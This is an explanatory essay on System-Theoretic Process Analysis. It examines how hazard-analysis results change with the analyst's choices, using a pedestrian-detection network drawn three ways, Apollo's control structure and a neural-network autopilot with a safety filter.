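# How far STPA results depend on the analyst and on the role given to a learned component

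## What STPA is and where the analyst has to choose

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that engineers use to work out in advance how a system could injure people or cause some other serious loss. It grew out of the work of Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT. The practical guide to it is the *STPA Handbook* by Leveson and Thomas (2018). A formal standard, SAE's *J3307_202503 System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (2025), sets out the terminology, the steps and the documents an analysis has to produce.

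In STPA, the analyst draws the system as controllers that act on processes and get information back from them, then looks for ways each controller's actions could lead to harm. Analysts would have little to disagree about when drawing a valve and the computer that opens it. A trained model, whose behaviour comes from data, is harder to place. Two competent analysts may put it in different positions, and the unsafe behaviour they then look for depends partly on that choice.

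### Accidents as failures of control

Older hazard analysis methods focus on failures. Fault tree analysis works back from an accident through the failures that could combine to cause it. Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) traces the effects of each component's failure. Both suit systems whose parts act more or less independently and fail at random, which Leveson argues is not true of software and people.

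STPA rests on a different account, the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP). In STAMP, safety means keeping the behaviour of the whole system within limits, and accidents come from inadequate control over those limits. Control can be lost when a part breaks, but also when parts that all work to specification interact badly, as they did in the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. Its software had to shut down the descent engines when sensors on the landing legs detected touchdown, but those sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers could have expected this, but the software requirements did not mention it, and the software cut the engines 40 metres above the surface. In the workshop slides *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2024) points out that every component did what its designers had specified.

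### The four steps, on a train door

Thomas (2013), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, works through a small example with no learned component, an automatic controller for train doors. He numbers the steps differently from the *Handbook*, whose numbering is now usual.

**Step 1: losses and hazards.** A loss is an outcome that stakeholders will not accept. Here, passengers may fall out of the train, a closing door may hit them, or they may be unable to get out in an emergency. A hazard is a state of the whole system that, in bad enough conditions, leads to a loss. Thomas has three:

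- H-1: the doors close on a person in the doorway.
- H-2: the doors open while the train is moving or is not in a station.
- H-3: passengers or staff cannot get out during an emergency.

Leveson and Thomas say that a hazard should not name a component as its cause. One of their examples of this mistake is "brake failure", which commits the analyst to a cause before they have started looking for causes.

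**Step 2: the control structure.** The analyst now draws the diagram, which has a small vocabulary:

- A controller decides on control actions and issues them. It may be a person, an organisation or software; here it is the automatic door controller.
- A control action is a command, or some less direct act such as setting a procedure, by which a controller tries to change what lies below it. The door controller has two, "open" and "close".
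- A controlled process is what the controller acts on, in this case the doors.
- Feedback is information that goes back up to the controller, for example that the doorway is clear.
- A sensor is an element on the feedback path that detects the state of the process and reports it.
- A process model is what the controller takes to be the current state of the process. In software it is a set of stored values; in a person, engineers usually call it a mental model.

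By convention, control actions point down the page and feedback points up, so a component's height in the diagram shows its authority. Thomas's slides also list four conditions for control, which he takes from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby: the controller needs a goal, a way to affect the process, a way to observe it and a model of it.

**Step 3: unsafe control actions.** An unsafe control action (UCA) is a control action that leads to a hazard in a particular context. There are four ways for this to happen, and Thomas goes through them for both door commands:

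| Command | Controller does not give it | Controller gives it | Wrong time or order | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | in an emergency evacuation (H-3); after closing on someone in the doorway (H-1) | while the train is moving or away from a platform (H-2) | late, after an emergency has begun (H-3) | stops too soon in an emergency stop (H-3) |
| Close | before the train moves off (H-2) | with someone in the doorway (H-1); in an evacuation (H-3) | before passengers have finished getting on or off (H-1); after the train starts moving (H-2) | stops before the doors have fully closed (H-2) |

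Each entry, turned round, becomes a requirement: the controller must not command the doors open while the train is moving.

**Step 4: loss scenarios.** A loss scenario describes how a UCA could occur, or how a safe control action could fail to take effect. The cause may lie in the controller, the feedback, the path that carries the command or the process itself. If the controller closes the doors on a passenger, one explanation is that its process model wrongly showed the doorway as clear. The analyst then has to explain why the model was wrong. Perhaps a sensor failed, its signal came late, or the designers never provided a signal for an obstructed doorway. In the last case, the equipment worked as designed.

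### A diagram of functions

The diagram from step 2 models functions. Leveson and Thomas stress that it does not show physical layout and that its arrows need not correspond to wires. Air traffic control and a flight crew have no physical connection, but the diagram joins them because one gives instructions to the other. Labels also describe functions, so an analyst should write "Autobrake Controller" and leave out the circuit board it runs on. The box "Pilot" keeps its name whether the pilot sits in the aircraft or on the ground, and in an early design it may stand for automation.

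An element's place in the diagram is therefore relative to its neighbours. In the *Handbook*'s main example, the wheel brakes of an airliner, a computer called the Brake System Control Unit acts as a controller of the brakes, sending them commands and receiving wheel speeds. It is also a process controlled by the flight crew, who arm it, set it and can switch it off.

The analyst also chooses how much detail to show. Leveson and Thomas advise starting with a very abstract diagram and "zooming in". Two or three pilots can be one box, "flight crew", and a single arrow can represent a command to a drone that may pass through a console, a network switch, a satellite and a radio receiver. Leveson and Thomas also usually leave sensors out until step 4. This is harmless for a wheel-speed sensor, but it matters a good deal if the component the analyst calls a sensor is complicated. A sensor issues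 no control actions, so it gets no rows in the UCA table, and its faults can come up only later, as reasons why some other element acted wrongly.

Leveson and Thomas give several signs that something is a controller rather than just an influence on one: it makes decisions to achieve a goal, and it supervises and has authority over what lies below it. Being able to provoke a response is not enough. A high-temperature signal may cause a computer to turn on a fan, but the signal is still feedback. A pilot who declares an emergency obliges air traffic control to react, but has no authority over air traffic control. These signs work well for people in a chain of command and for software with a written specification. But a trained model may have neither a stated goal of its own nor any formal authority, while other software acts on nearly everything it outputs. In that case, the signs conflict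 on whether it is a controller.

Leveson and Thomas think beginners worry too much about who controls whom. Mistakes about this, they write, "usually do not have a significant impact on the results of the analysis." They argue that if an analyst draws control action X as feedback, Step 3 will miss the danger of X being absent or late, but Step 4 will find it when the analyst looks for problems with feedback.

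The argument has some force, and it means that anyone comparing two analyses should look at their scenarios as well as their UCA tables. But the *Handbook* supports it with only this one example and no count of cases. In step 4 the analyst starts from a UCA and works backward, so they will find a problem with feedback X only if the element that receives X has some UCA that leads back to it. The label may also change the requirement. If X is labelled a control action, step 3 produces a rule for the element that sends it, whereas if X is labelled feedback, the requirement is whatever remedy the analyst thinks of in step 4, which may be a second sensor or a more cautious receiver. Mislabelling an arrow is also a smaller mistake than leaving out a controller.

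### Where judgment enters

Much of STPA is fixed, including the four types of UCA, which Leveson and Thomas call provably complete. The analyst supplies the rest, roughly in this order:

1. The losses. In Thomas's analysis, a train that stops at a platform and keeps its doors shut is not hazardous, since none of the three hazards covers it. He notes that it would be if the analysis counted inconvenience to passengers.
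2. The system boundary. To Leveson and Thomas a system is "an abstraction conceived by the analyst", and they recommend including the parts over which the designers have some control. For a nuclear plant that takes in the release of radioactive material and leaves out the wind. Other cases are less clear. An airline's model of an airport has check-in counters and taxiways in it, while a shopkeeper's has shops and customers.
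3. What counts as a controller, and so which elements get a UCA table of their own.
4. The level of detail. The wheel brakes can be one box, or a control unit and brakes, or a control unit with two controllers inside it, and a later diagram in the *Handbook* goes down to individual hydraulic valves. Each added controller brings commands that need analysing. The SAE standard has an appendix on how the steps apply at different levels of abstraction, according to the contents that MIT STAMP Workshop's *The First Cross-Industry STPA Standard* (2025) gives for it.
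5. The grouping of scenarios. In one *Handbook* scenario the control unit does not brake on landing because its process model still has the aircraft in the air. Under that single heading come a wet runway, a filter that delays the wheel-speed signal, conflicting signals in a crosswind, failed speed sensors and failed ground switches. Another analyst might write five scenarios. Leveson and Thomas do warn against bare lists of single causes, because such lists hide the way causes combine, but that still leaves open where one scenario stops and the next begins.

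The fourth item includes the analyst's choice of which contexts to consider in step 3, as well as the detail in the diagram. Thomas wrote in his thesis that people had until then found unsafe control actions ad hoc, and he proposed a stricter procedure. It splits each unsafe control action into the controller, the type, the action and the context, then splits the context into variables and their values. If an analyst picks four variables for the train door (moving or stopped, at a platform or not, doorway clear or blocked, emergency or none), they have sixteen combinations to judge for each command. A fifth variable with two values makes thirty-two. The procedure makes it much harder to skip a combination, but Thomas concedes that it still relies on the user to identify the relevant variables.

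Even the columns of the UCA table leave the analyst some choice. Thomas lists "doors open before the train has stopped" under wrong timing and notes that it is the same as opening them while the train is in motion, which he already lists under another heading. Comparing two analyses by counting UCAs will therefore pick up minor differences like this along with the serious ones.

The order of the steps limits how much a change to the control structure diagram affects the rest of the analysis. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) deals with the boundary and the hazards before the control structure, and the *Handbook* keeps that order. The analyst therefore lists the hazards before giving any element a role, that is, a place in the diagram as controller, sensor or controlled process. Redrawing a controller as a sensor changes the UCAs, and the loss scenarios with them, but the doors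 closing on a passenger remains a hazard. However, every UCA has to trace to a hazard, and when one does not, Leveson and Thomas tell the analyst to consider whether a hazard is missing. A new role can thus lead to a new hazard if it produces a UCA that traces to none of the listed hazards and the analyst then revises the list.

### Repeating a result, agreeing on it, and being right

"Depends on the analyst" can mean several things. Intra-rater reliability concerns whether the same person produces the same analysis when given the same system again some months later. Inter-rater reliability concerns whether different people produce the same analysis, and researchers can measure it by giving several analysts one system and comparing their results. Validity concerns how well a result matches an independent standard, such as a list drawn up by experts or the accidents that later happened.

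An analysis can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Two analysts of the train door might agree perfectly but both forget about emergencies, and so miss the danger to passengers trapped inside. An analyst might also draw diagrams in the same peculiar way for years, and so be consistent without matching colleagues. If one analyst draws a signal as a command and another draws it as feedback, their UCA tables will disagree, but if Leveson and Thomas are right about step 4, both may still identify the same dangers. The agreement a study finds will therefore depend on which step's output it compares and how it matches items that differ in wording.

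It is hard to find a standard for judging whether STPA results are valid. A reference list written by experts depends on their own choices about boundary and detail. Accidents are better evidence, but they are rare, and a hazard that has not yet caused one may still be real. Leveson and Thomas report that in all the many comparisons with older methods, STPA found every causal scenario the others found and some they missed. They also report that in some cases only STPA found the cause of a past accident that the analysts had not been told about. This second finding would be strong evidence of validity if the cases were described, but the *Handbook* deliberately omits references, and the claim comes from the people who developed the method. The finding also leaves open whether other analysts using STPA would have found the same causes.

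## A pedestrian detector drawn as sensor, controller and controlled process

The example in this section is an invented car that brakes by itself for pedestrians. It is much simpler than a real car, and the numbers are made up. A camera takes pictures of the road. A detection network, trained on pictures of streets, gives each candidate pedestrian in a picture a score between 0 and 1 and lists those that score 0.5 or more. The braking logic, an ordinary hand-written program, reads the list, works out whether the car is going to hit anyone, and if so commands the brakes.

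The fault is the same in all three drawings. At night, a pedestrian in dark clothes crosses the road ahead. A person could make her out in the image, but the network scores her at 0.35, so she does not go on the list. The braking logic does not command the brakes, and the car hits her.

Step 1 gives two hazards, both stated without reference to the camera or the network. H-1 is that the car comes too close to a pedestrian. H-2 is that it comes too close to another vehicle, which can happen if it brakes for a pedestrian who isn't there while a lorry is close behind.

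### Four classes of loss scenario

To say where the missed pedestrian belongs in an analysis, it helps to have a fixed way of writing loss scenarios. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, provides one. It responds to a complaint from users that step 3 has a strict format while step 4 "feels ad-hoc". He sorts scenarios into four classes by the part of the control loop that goes wrong, and writes each as a pair of statements. The exact words depend on the type of UCA. For a command that the controller should have given and did not, they are roughly these:

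| Class | The two statements | With the braking logic as controller |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe controller behaviour | The controller does not give the command in the context. It received feedback or other input that indicates the context. | The logic does not brake, although its input shows a pedestrian in the path. |
| 2. Unsafe feedback path | The feedback or other input that the controller receives does not adequately indicate the context. The context is true. | A pedestrian is in the path, but the logic's input does not show her. |
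| 3. Unsafe control path | The controller gives the command in the context. The controlled process does not receive it. | The logic commands the brakes, but a broken wire stops the command. |
| 4. Unsafe process behaviour | The controlled process receives the command in the context. It does not respond as it should. | The brakes get the command, but hydraulic pressure is too low. |

For a command that the controller should not have given, class 3 instead covers cases where the controller does not give the command but the process receives it anyway. In class 4, the process does not receive the command but behaves as if it had. Classes 1 and 2 explain how a UCA came about, while classes 3 and 4 assume that the controller acted correctly and describe how the hazard can still arise. Thomas's *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios* (2024), another version of the same slides, uses "inadequate"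 where this one uses "unsafe". One advantage he lists is that results depend less on who does the analysis.

After writing the two statements, the analyst looks for causes, and two of Thomas's rules matter in the pedestrian case. When refining a class 1 scenario, the analyst stops at the boundary of the controller and leaves the source of any bad input to class 2. If a bad input turns out to be an unsafe command from another controller, the analyst records that command as a new UCA in step 3 and analyses it separately. Both rules apply only once the analyst has decided which boxes are controllers, so the same fault can change class when the diagram changes.

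### Drawing A: the network as a sensor

In drawing A, the braking logic is the only controller. Its one control action is "brake", and its feedback is the list of pedestrians. The camera and the network are both on the feedback path, so an analyst who leaves sensors out until step 4 will not draw either of them before then.

There is one controller with one command, so step 3 has four slots to fill:

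- Not given: the logic does not brake when a pedestrian is in the path (H-1).
- Given: it brakes when the path is clear and another vehicle is close behind (H-2).
- Wrong time: it brakes too late to stop before reaching the pedestrian (H-1).
- Wrong duration: it releases the brakes while she is still in the path (H-1).

The missed detection is a cause of the UCA in the "not given" slot. Leveson and Thomas insist that a UCA's context should be the true state of the world, so an analyst should not write "when the logic wrongly treats the road as clear". That is a cause and belongs in step 4, where the miss is a class 2 scenario, in which a pedestrian is in the path but not on the list.

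Thomas then has the analyst look for causes that involve a failure and causes that do not. For the Mars Polar Lander, he finds the non-failure cause by reasoning backwards through the sensor. A working sensor reports touchdown when vibration goes above a certain level, so the engineers should ask what could shake the legs that hard in the air.

This reasoning is much harder with a trained network. Nobody can describe the images that score below 0.5 as briefly as "vibration above X", so the analyst cannot deduce from the missing entry what must have been in front of the camera. The analyst can still ask the engineers, and Thomas reports that experts on one real project answered a question of this kind in under fifteen minutes. The analyst can also test the network at night. Either way, the result is a list of conditions, such as dark clothing, rain and oncoming headlights, with no good way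 to tell whether it is complete.

Thomas's remedies for the lander include a second source of information, such as a radar altimeter, and a rule that ignores very brief touchdown signals. For the pedestrian detector, the equivalents might be a thermal camera and a lower top speed at night. He adds that a feedback problem does not have to be fixed on the feedback path.

Drawing A makes it easy to overlook how the network was developed. The *Handbook*'s list of sensor problems includes failures, loss of power, delay, inaccuracy, incorrect configuration and flaws in the specification. The last two could lead a patient analyst to the 0.5 cut-off and to a training set with few night pictures, respectively. But no box in the diagram represents the people who chose these, so the analyst does not have to consider what other mistakes they might make.

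### Drawing B: the network as a controller

Drawing B shows the same car with the same software. The analyst now describes an entry on the list as a command, "pedestrian alert", which the network sends to the braking logic. The network becomes a controller, with the camera picture as its input and the braking logic as its controlled process.

The network's command brings four more slots, making eight:

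- Not given: the network does not alert when a pedestrian is in the path (H-1).
- Given: it alerts when the path is clear (H-2).
- Wrong time: it alerts too late for the car to stop (H-1).
- Wrong duration: it stops alerting while the pedestrian is still in the path (H-1).

The counting rule gives four slots for each pair of controller and control action, and each slot is a question the analyst has to ask. The number of UCAs they find can differ, since Leveson and Thomas say a slot may hold none, one or several. They also say the wrong-duration type applies only to commands that last for some time, so the last slot stays empty if the alert is a single message.

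Missing the pedestrian is now a UCA of its own, the first on the list. Its scenario is class 1, because the network did not alert although the picture showed a pedestrian. The miss is also still the reason the braking logic did not brake. Under Thomas's rule for inputs that are themselves UCAs, the analyst records the missing alert in step 3 and analyses it there.

For a class 1 scenario the question is why the controller would make this decision. Thomas gives six places to look, which for the network might go as follows:

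- Responsibilities. The designers may have asked only for alerts about people on foot, which leaves out someone pushing a loaded bicycle.
- Control algorithm. The cut-off is 0.5 and the score was 0.35.
- Process model. This is awkward to fill in. A network that handles each picture separately stores nothing about the road from one picture to the next.
- Interpretation of the input. The training pictures may have come mostly from daytime streets.
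- State or mode. The car may switch to a smaller network when its computer overheats.
- Other inputs. A map that marks the road as closed to pedestrians may lower the scores.

An analyst could reach most of these from drawing A as well, but in drawing B they are the standard questions for a controller.

Drawing B also separates the camera from the network. If the headlights do not reach the pedestrian and the picture is black where she stands, the scenario behind the missing alert is class 2, because the network's input was bad. In drawing A, a dark picture and a missed detection are both problems on one feedback path. However, drawing B also requires the analyst to judge whether the picture "correctly indicates" a pedestrian, which at night is often a matter of degree. If a person can find her only after brightening the picture, one analyst may count the picture as good and recommend retraining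 the network, while another may count it as bad and recommend a better camera.

Drawing B leaves out the score of 0.35, because an alert either occurs or does not. The analyst therefore has less reason to ask whether the braking logic could use low scores, for example by slowing down a little, than if the diagram showed the list of pedestrians as feedback. The analyst may also spend so much effort on the network's UCAs that they forget to ask why the braking logic relies on a single source.

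The safety requirement also changes, because inverting the new UCA gives "the network must alert when a pedestrian is in the path". No developer can show that a trained detector does this every time. A developer could promise that it will miss no more than a certain fraction of pedestrians, but Leveson, in her *Handbook* chapter, calls for safety requirements that are "functional but not probabilistic". In practice the designers would have to accept that the network will sometimes violate the requirement, and make another part of the car responsible for handling those failures.

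### Drawing C: the network as the developers' process

Drawing C adds the developers to drawing B. The developers train the network and can send a new version to cars already on the road or withdraw a bad one. Their control action is "change the network in use", and their feedback comes from test results and reports from the road. The network is the process they control, but it also still controls the braking logic, just as the *Handbook*'s brake control unit is both a controller and a controlled process.

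There are now three pairs and twelve slots. The total depends on how finely the analyst divides the commands, so an analyst who treats updating and withdrawing as two control actions has sixteen slots. An analyst who adds the developers to drawing A has eight, the same number as in drawing B, but with different questions in them.

The developers' UCAs are of another kind from those inside the car:

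- Not given: they do not change the network when it misses pedestrians at night (H-1).
- Given: they install a version that misses people whom the old one detected (H-1).
- Wrong time: they send a new version before testing it on night pictures, or months after the first reports (H-1).
- Wrong duration: they stop sending out a good update before all the cars have it (H-1).

The four classes of scenario give different reasons why the network could still be missing pedestrians after the first accident. In class 1, reports of the misses reached the developers, who decided that the network's average performance was good enough. In class 2, no reports reached them. This seems quite likely, because a car keeps no record of a pedestrian its network did not detect, so a miss goes unnoticed unless there is a collision or someone watches the recordings. In class 3, the developers released a good update,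 but some cars never downloaded it.

In class 4, the car has received a proper update but the network still misses the pedestrian. A trained model fits this class fairly well. A programmer can correct the braking logic by writing down the new behaviour, but developers correct the network by adding night pictures to its training set, retraining it and testing it. They may find that it does better on average but still gives this pedestrian a score of 0.35.

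The classification depends partly on whether the update was "proper". If the developers added only a handful of night pictures, their update was inadequate, and Leveson and Thomas count an insufficient command as one way that giving a command can be unsafe. The miss then follows from a UCA by the developers. The analyst has to decide how many pictures would have been enough, which even the developers may not know.

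The risk with drawing C is that the analyst overlooks the immediate hazard. The braking logic has perhaps a second to act, while the developers take weeks, so a rule that they must withdraw a network that misses pedestrians does not protect the first pedestrian it misses. None of the three drawings includes a driver. An analyst who thinks that someone in the car can be relied on to brake would add another controller and another four slots.

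### What stays and what moves

| | A: network as sensor | B: network as controller | C: network also as developers' process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Car comes too close to a pedestrian | Same | Same |
| Physical fault | Score of 0.35, no entry on the list | Same | Same |
| UCA slots | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Place of the miss | Class 2 scenario behind the braking logic's UCA | UCA by the network, with a class 1 scenario behind it | As in B; if it persists after a proper update, also a class 4 scenario for the developers |
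| Main question | Why did the logic's input not show the pedestrian? | Why did the network not alert, given that picture? | Why did the developers not correct the network, or why did the correction not work? |
| Who must meet the resulting constraint | The braking logic, with help from better feedback | The network, so in practice its supplier | The developers too, as an organisation |
| Easy to overlook | The cut-off, the training data and the people who chose them | The unused score of 0.35; the reliance on one source | What the car should do until the next update |

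The missed pedestrian appears in every column. This somewhat supports Leveson and Thomas's view that drawing a command as feedback, which is the difference between drawings A and B, does little harm.

Their argument does not cover the difference between those two and drawing C. Drawing A has no equivalent of a release that makes the network worse, or an update that half the cars never receive. An analyst might think of these from the "changes over time" that the *Handbook* lists among the causes of sensor problems, but they would have to make the connection unprompted. Because the example is constructed, it can show only that analysts could miss such things, not how often they do.

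The choice of drawing also affects who is responsible. In drawing A, the constraint from step 3 applies to the braking logic, which cannot meet it with the input it has. In drawing B, there is also a constraint on the network. If one company makes the braking logic and another supplies the network, the first demand falls on the braking logic's maker in drawing A and on the network's supplier in drawing B.

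### How much the design settles

Some of what separates the drawings is a matter of how engineers built the car, and the analyst can look it up.

One such fact is the content of the network's output. "Pedestrian, 14 metres ahead" reports a state, whereas "brake now" would request a change. A list of pedestrians is much like the *Handbook*'s high-temperature signal, which counts as feedback, and this favours drawing A. But the wording of a message is weak evidence by itself, because an engineer could rename the message from "pedestrian ahead" to "stop" without changing how the car behaves.

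The analyst learns more from knowing who sets the cut-off. A higher cut-off means more missed pedestrians and a lower one means more needless braking, so whoever picks 0.5 is making a purposeful decision of the sort that Leveson and Thomas associate with control. If the engineers move the cut-off from the network to the braking logic, the network passes on every score. The logic then receives the pedestrian's score of 0.35 and does not brake, even though its input weakly indicated a pedestrian. In drawing A, this design change moves the miss from class 2 to class 1 without the analyst redrawing anything, and the requirement now falls on the people who write the logic.

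Something similar happens in a system with no learned component, which Thomas (2020) describes in *A Systems Approach to Safety using STAMP/STPA*. A digital controller shuts down an industrial process if its cooling is inadequate. The controller treats a flow sensor as faulty if the signal goes above 20.32 milliamps, which corresponds to 60 gallons a minute, and shuts the process down if all three flow sensors look faulty. A probability calculation based on sensor failures estimated about one unnecessary shutdown every 757 years. But every nine months maintenance staff run both pumps together, which takes the flow above 60 gallons a minute, and the controller shuts down the process even though its cooling is adequate.

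The signals correctly showed a high flow, and the controller misinterpreted them, which makes this a class 1 scenario. If the engineers had put the fault check inside the sensors, the controller would have received three "faulty" messages, and the same shutdown would be class 2.

An alert from the network can be a control action even if the braking logic is free to ignore it. Leveson and Thomas point out that pilots may disobey air traffic control and are still subject to its authority. The braking logic in this car is a controller because it combines the list with the car's speed and course, and does not brake for someone standing on the pavement. If it passed every alert straight to the brakes, it would be closer to an actuator, and the analyst would do better to draw the network as controlling the brakes directly. That drawing has one pair of controller and controlled process, and so four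 classes of scenario. A missed pedestrian is class 1, and an alert that the logic drops is class 3.

Whoever can replace the network in use or switch it off has authority over it, and most companies will have a document that identifies them. If the maker updates cars over the air, the developers control the network while it is on the road. If the network stays fixed for the life of the car, they control it up to the sale and afterwards can only recall cars. These facts determine what the developers' box should contain, but whether to draw the box at all depends on where the analyst puts the system boundary. Leveson's chapter in the *Handbook* gives an example with one hierarchy for development and another for operations. An analyst concerned only with the car's behaviour on the road could leave out the development hierarchy without saying anything false.

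### Apollo at three levels of detail

Thomas includes a control structure, drawn at three levels, for a test car running version 2.0 of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. The structure shows how much depends on the level of detail.

At the first level the whole car is one box, surrounded by the people who run the test programme: programme management, an engineering team, safety engineers, system integrators, test route planners, trainers, lawyers, safety drivers and post-drive reviewers. Several of the connections are labelled "go/no-go". The second level has a pilot and a copilot, a screen interface, an emergency stop, the sensors, the car itself (a Lincoln MKZ) and the Apollo software as a single box. The third level splits the software into modules for perception, prediction, planning, control, localisation and routing, along with a map and a monitor.

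Suppose this car misses a pedestrian who is visible in the camera picture. At the second level, the software receives a picture with the pedestrian in it and does not brake, so the miss is a class 1 scenario. At the third level, the planning module receives a description of the scene that omits the pedestrian, so the miss is class 2. Each classification is right for its diagram, even though the same person drew both diagrams of the same car.

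The labels on the third level mostly fit the facts about interfaces. "Objects, scenery", presumably what perception passes on, describes a state, while "desired trajectory" and "actuation (throttle, brake, steer, shift)" describe actions to be carried out. By that test perception is nearer to drawing A than to drawing B. But it has a box among the other modules, and the *Handbook* allows for connections that are neither commands nor feedback, such as information exchanged between two controllers at the same level. An analyst could draw perception as supplying planning with such information. The class would be the same either way, since Thomas's wording for class 2 covers "feedback (or other inputs)".

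The number of UCA slots also depends on how the analyst reads the diagram. The label "Actuation" covers four commands, which are throttle, brake, steering and gear shift. The control module has four slots if the analyst counts actuation as a single control action, and sixteen if they count each command separately.

The first level corresponds to drawing C, except that "developers" has become a set of jobs. This matters for the class 2 scenario in which no reports of missed pedestrians reach the people who could act on them. Post-drive reviewers, judging by their title, review what happened on a drive, so they would be the natural people to notice a pedestrian the software missed. An analyst who draws a single "developers" box may never ask whether anyone has that job.

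### Is a role a fact or a choice?

The *Handbook* gives good reason to treat a component's role as a fact. Its signs of control are purpose, supervision and authority, and authority at least leaves evidence in interface specifications, software permissions and job descriptions. If one analyst says that the network commands the braking logic and another says that it only informs that logic, they can check this evidence, and one of them may be wrong. Such an error may send a requirement to a supplier who has no power to meet it, while the people who set the cut-off get none.

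Someone who thinks that roles are chosen could accept all of this and still point to Apollo, where a missed pedestrian is a fault inside a controller at one level and a fault in a controller's input at the next. No specification determines which level to use. Documents also leave some questions about purpose open. In training, the developers penalise the network for missed pedestrians and for false alarms, in some proportion. An analyst could call that balance the network's goal, which makes the network look like a controller, or could equally call it the developers' goal, which the network serves without having a goal of its own, as a thermometer does.

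Thomas's own account of models also supports this view. In the 2020 slides he quotes the statistician George Box's remark that all models are wrong but some are useful, and compares several diagrams of engineered systems. A reliability block diagram emphasises redundancy, a piping diagram physical flows, and a control structure control relationships. Each leaves out what the others include. If a control structure is a model of this kind, the network may have no single true role, and a sensible analyst would draw the car more than once.

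This view can excuse too much. A diagram can leave things out and still be accurate, as drawing A does with the developers. Drawing B, however, claims that the network in this car has authority over the braking logic, and most of the evidence is against that. The network reports what is in the picture, and the logic decides whether to brake. The only evidence for drawing B's claim is that the 0.5 cut-off belongs to the network. An analyst who took the interfaces seriously would probably draw the network as a sensor and put the developers above it, which gives eight slots. They could still use drawing B's questions about training pictures and cut-offs when looking for causes in step 4, because Thomas's six places to look are useful for any component that turns an input into a decision.

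The facts of the design can rule out a drawing once the analyst has fixed the boundary and the level of detail, but they do much less to settle those two choices. Two analysts who agree about every interface in this car could still end up with different numbers of slots, four and eight, only because one of them counted the developers as part of the system.

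## A neural-network autopilot with a safety filter

The pedestrian detector was hard to place because its output is only a list of what is on the road. A network that flies an aircraft looks easier to place, since its outputs are commands for pitch, roll, speed and yaw. In 2022, researchers funded by the US Air Force Research Laboratory published an STPA of such a network. A monitor between the network and the aircraft changes any command that would break a safety limit. Engineers call this run-time assurance, or a safety filter. In *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control*, Hess, Piscol and colleagues (2026) argue for such filters because data-based control methods often have few formal guarantees.

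### The flight test

The researchers analysed Have Leash, a flight test that was still being planned. Two aircraft take off under human control and fly to a test range over Edwards Air Force Base. The pilot of the lead aircraft flies set manoeuvres. The second aircraft, the wingman, stands in for an unmanned aircraft and is either a Learjet or VISTA, a modified F-16. It carries a safety pilot, who can take control at any time, and a test engineer, who turns the network on and off. The network has to perform a "rejoin", bringing the wingman to a set distance and angle behind the lead and keeping it there. The analysis covers only the time when the network is on.

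The filter enforces two limits. One is a geofence, the boundary of the permitted airspace. The other is a minimum distance from the lead, which the wingman respects as long as

√(ΔE² + ΔN² + ΔU²) − ρ ≥ 0

where ΔE, ΔN and ΔU are the differences between the two aircraft's positions (east, north and up) and ρ is the minimum safe distance. If the network's command respects both limits, the filter passes it on unchanged. If not, the filter sends the closest safe command instead.

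The system has two more safeguards, an envelope monitor and a safety pilot. The monitor watches quantities such as angle of attack and load, and hands control to the pilot if one goes out of range. The pilot also watches for trouble and can take over without waiting for the monitor. A control selector sends the airframe either the filtered command or the pilot's.

### What the analysts drew and found

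Step 1 gave five losses and six hazards. Four hazards are about flying: the aircraft comes too close to something, goes out of control, leaves its airspace or manoeuvres too violently. In the other two, the aircraft does not keep its test data or does not carry out the planned operations.

The control structure has two levels. The upper level has four boxes (ground station, lead, wingman and other aircraft) with nine signals between them. The lower level opens up the wingman, with seventeen signals between the network, the filter, the selector, the envelope monitor, the airframe, a data recorder and the people on board. The analysts published tables for eight of the twenty-six signals and described the results as work in progress. A count of those tables gives:

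| Signal | Kind of signal | UCAs | Requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead to wingman | Mostly information | 42 | 42 |
| Network to filter | Command | 4 | 5 |
| Filter to selector | Command | 5 | 16 |
| Selector to airframe | Command | 4 | 9 |
| Airframe to crew and computers | Feedback | 3 | 3 |
| Safety pilot to selector | Command | 5 | 5 |
| Envelope monitor to selector | Command | 4 | 4 |
| Envelope monitor to safety pilot | Feedback | 2 | 2 |

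The network's most serious UCA is a command that would bring the aircraft too close together, take it out of its airspace or make it lose control. The analysts give one scenario for this UCA, in which the network's training did not take safety limits into account. The matching requirement is to train the network with penalties for approaching those limits, with the filter running, or both. The filter has almost the same UCA, but the analysts give nine scenarios for it. These include a faulty position report, a mistake in the minimum distance, and one computer sending speeds in feet per second while the other reads them as knots.

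The third column contains UCAs for feedback as well as for commands, which departs from the method in the *STPA Handbook*. The analysts asked what would happen if each signal in the tables were wrong, missing or late. Step 3 therefore depends much less on whether a signal is drawn as a command or as feedback, which was the difference between the first two drawings of the pedestrian detector. This approach also makes the tables long. Of the 42 rows for the lead's signal, 29 come from asking separately about parts of the position report, such as the timestamp, the remaining fuel and the wind. An analyst who treated the report as one signal would have had 13 rows.

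### Where the filter belongs

Suppose the test engineer enters too small a minimum distance. The network then turns too close to the lead, and the filter lets the command through. The STPA result for this scenario depends on how the analyst draws the filter in the control structure.

The Have Leash analysts drew two controllers in series, which gives two UCAs, one for the network's turn and one for the filter's command. The second leads to the mistaken distance, and then to a requirement that the interface check that value for plausibility. There is good reason to call the filter a controller, because it has a purpose and chooses its own commands. If the network stops sending anything, the filter must continue the network's last command or hold the current manoeuvre. The filter also has a better claim than the network if authority is the test, because it can overrule the network, which has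 no authority over it and whose output the analysts call the "desired" command.

An analyst could also merge the network and the filter into one box, "autopilot", as Leveson and Thomas merge two or three pilots into "flight crew". The mistake then gives one UCA, explained by two faults inside the box. But if the network orders a dangerous turn and the filter corrects it, the box gives no unsafe command, so step 3 lists no UCA. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts not to drop a UCA because a safeguard exists, since in the worst case the safeguard will not work. Merging the boxes drops the UCA without anyone having to argue that the filter is good enough.

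A third option is to treat the filter as equipment on the control path, like an actuator. This fits badly because a control path is at fault if it loses or changes a command, and here the filter delivered exactly what the network sent. An analyst with this diagram would trace the unsafe turn to the network's training and might never consider the minimum distance. The control selector fits the description much better because it only switches between two inputs, yet the analysts gave it four UCAs.

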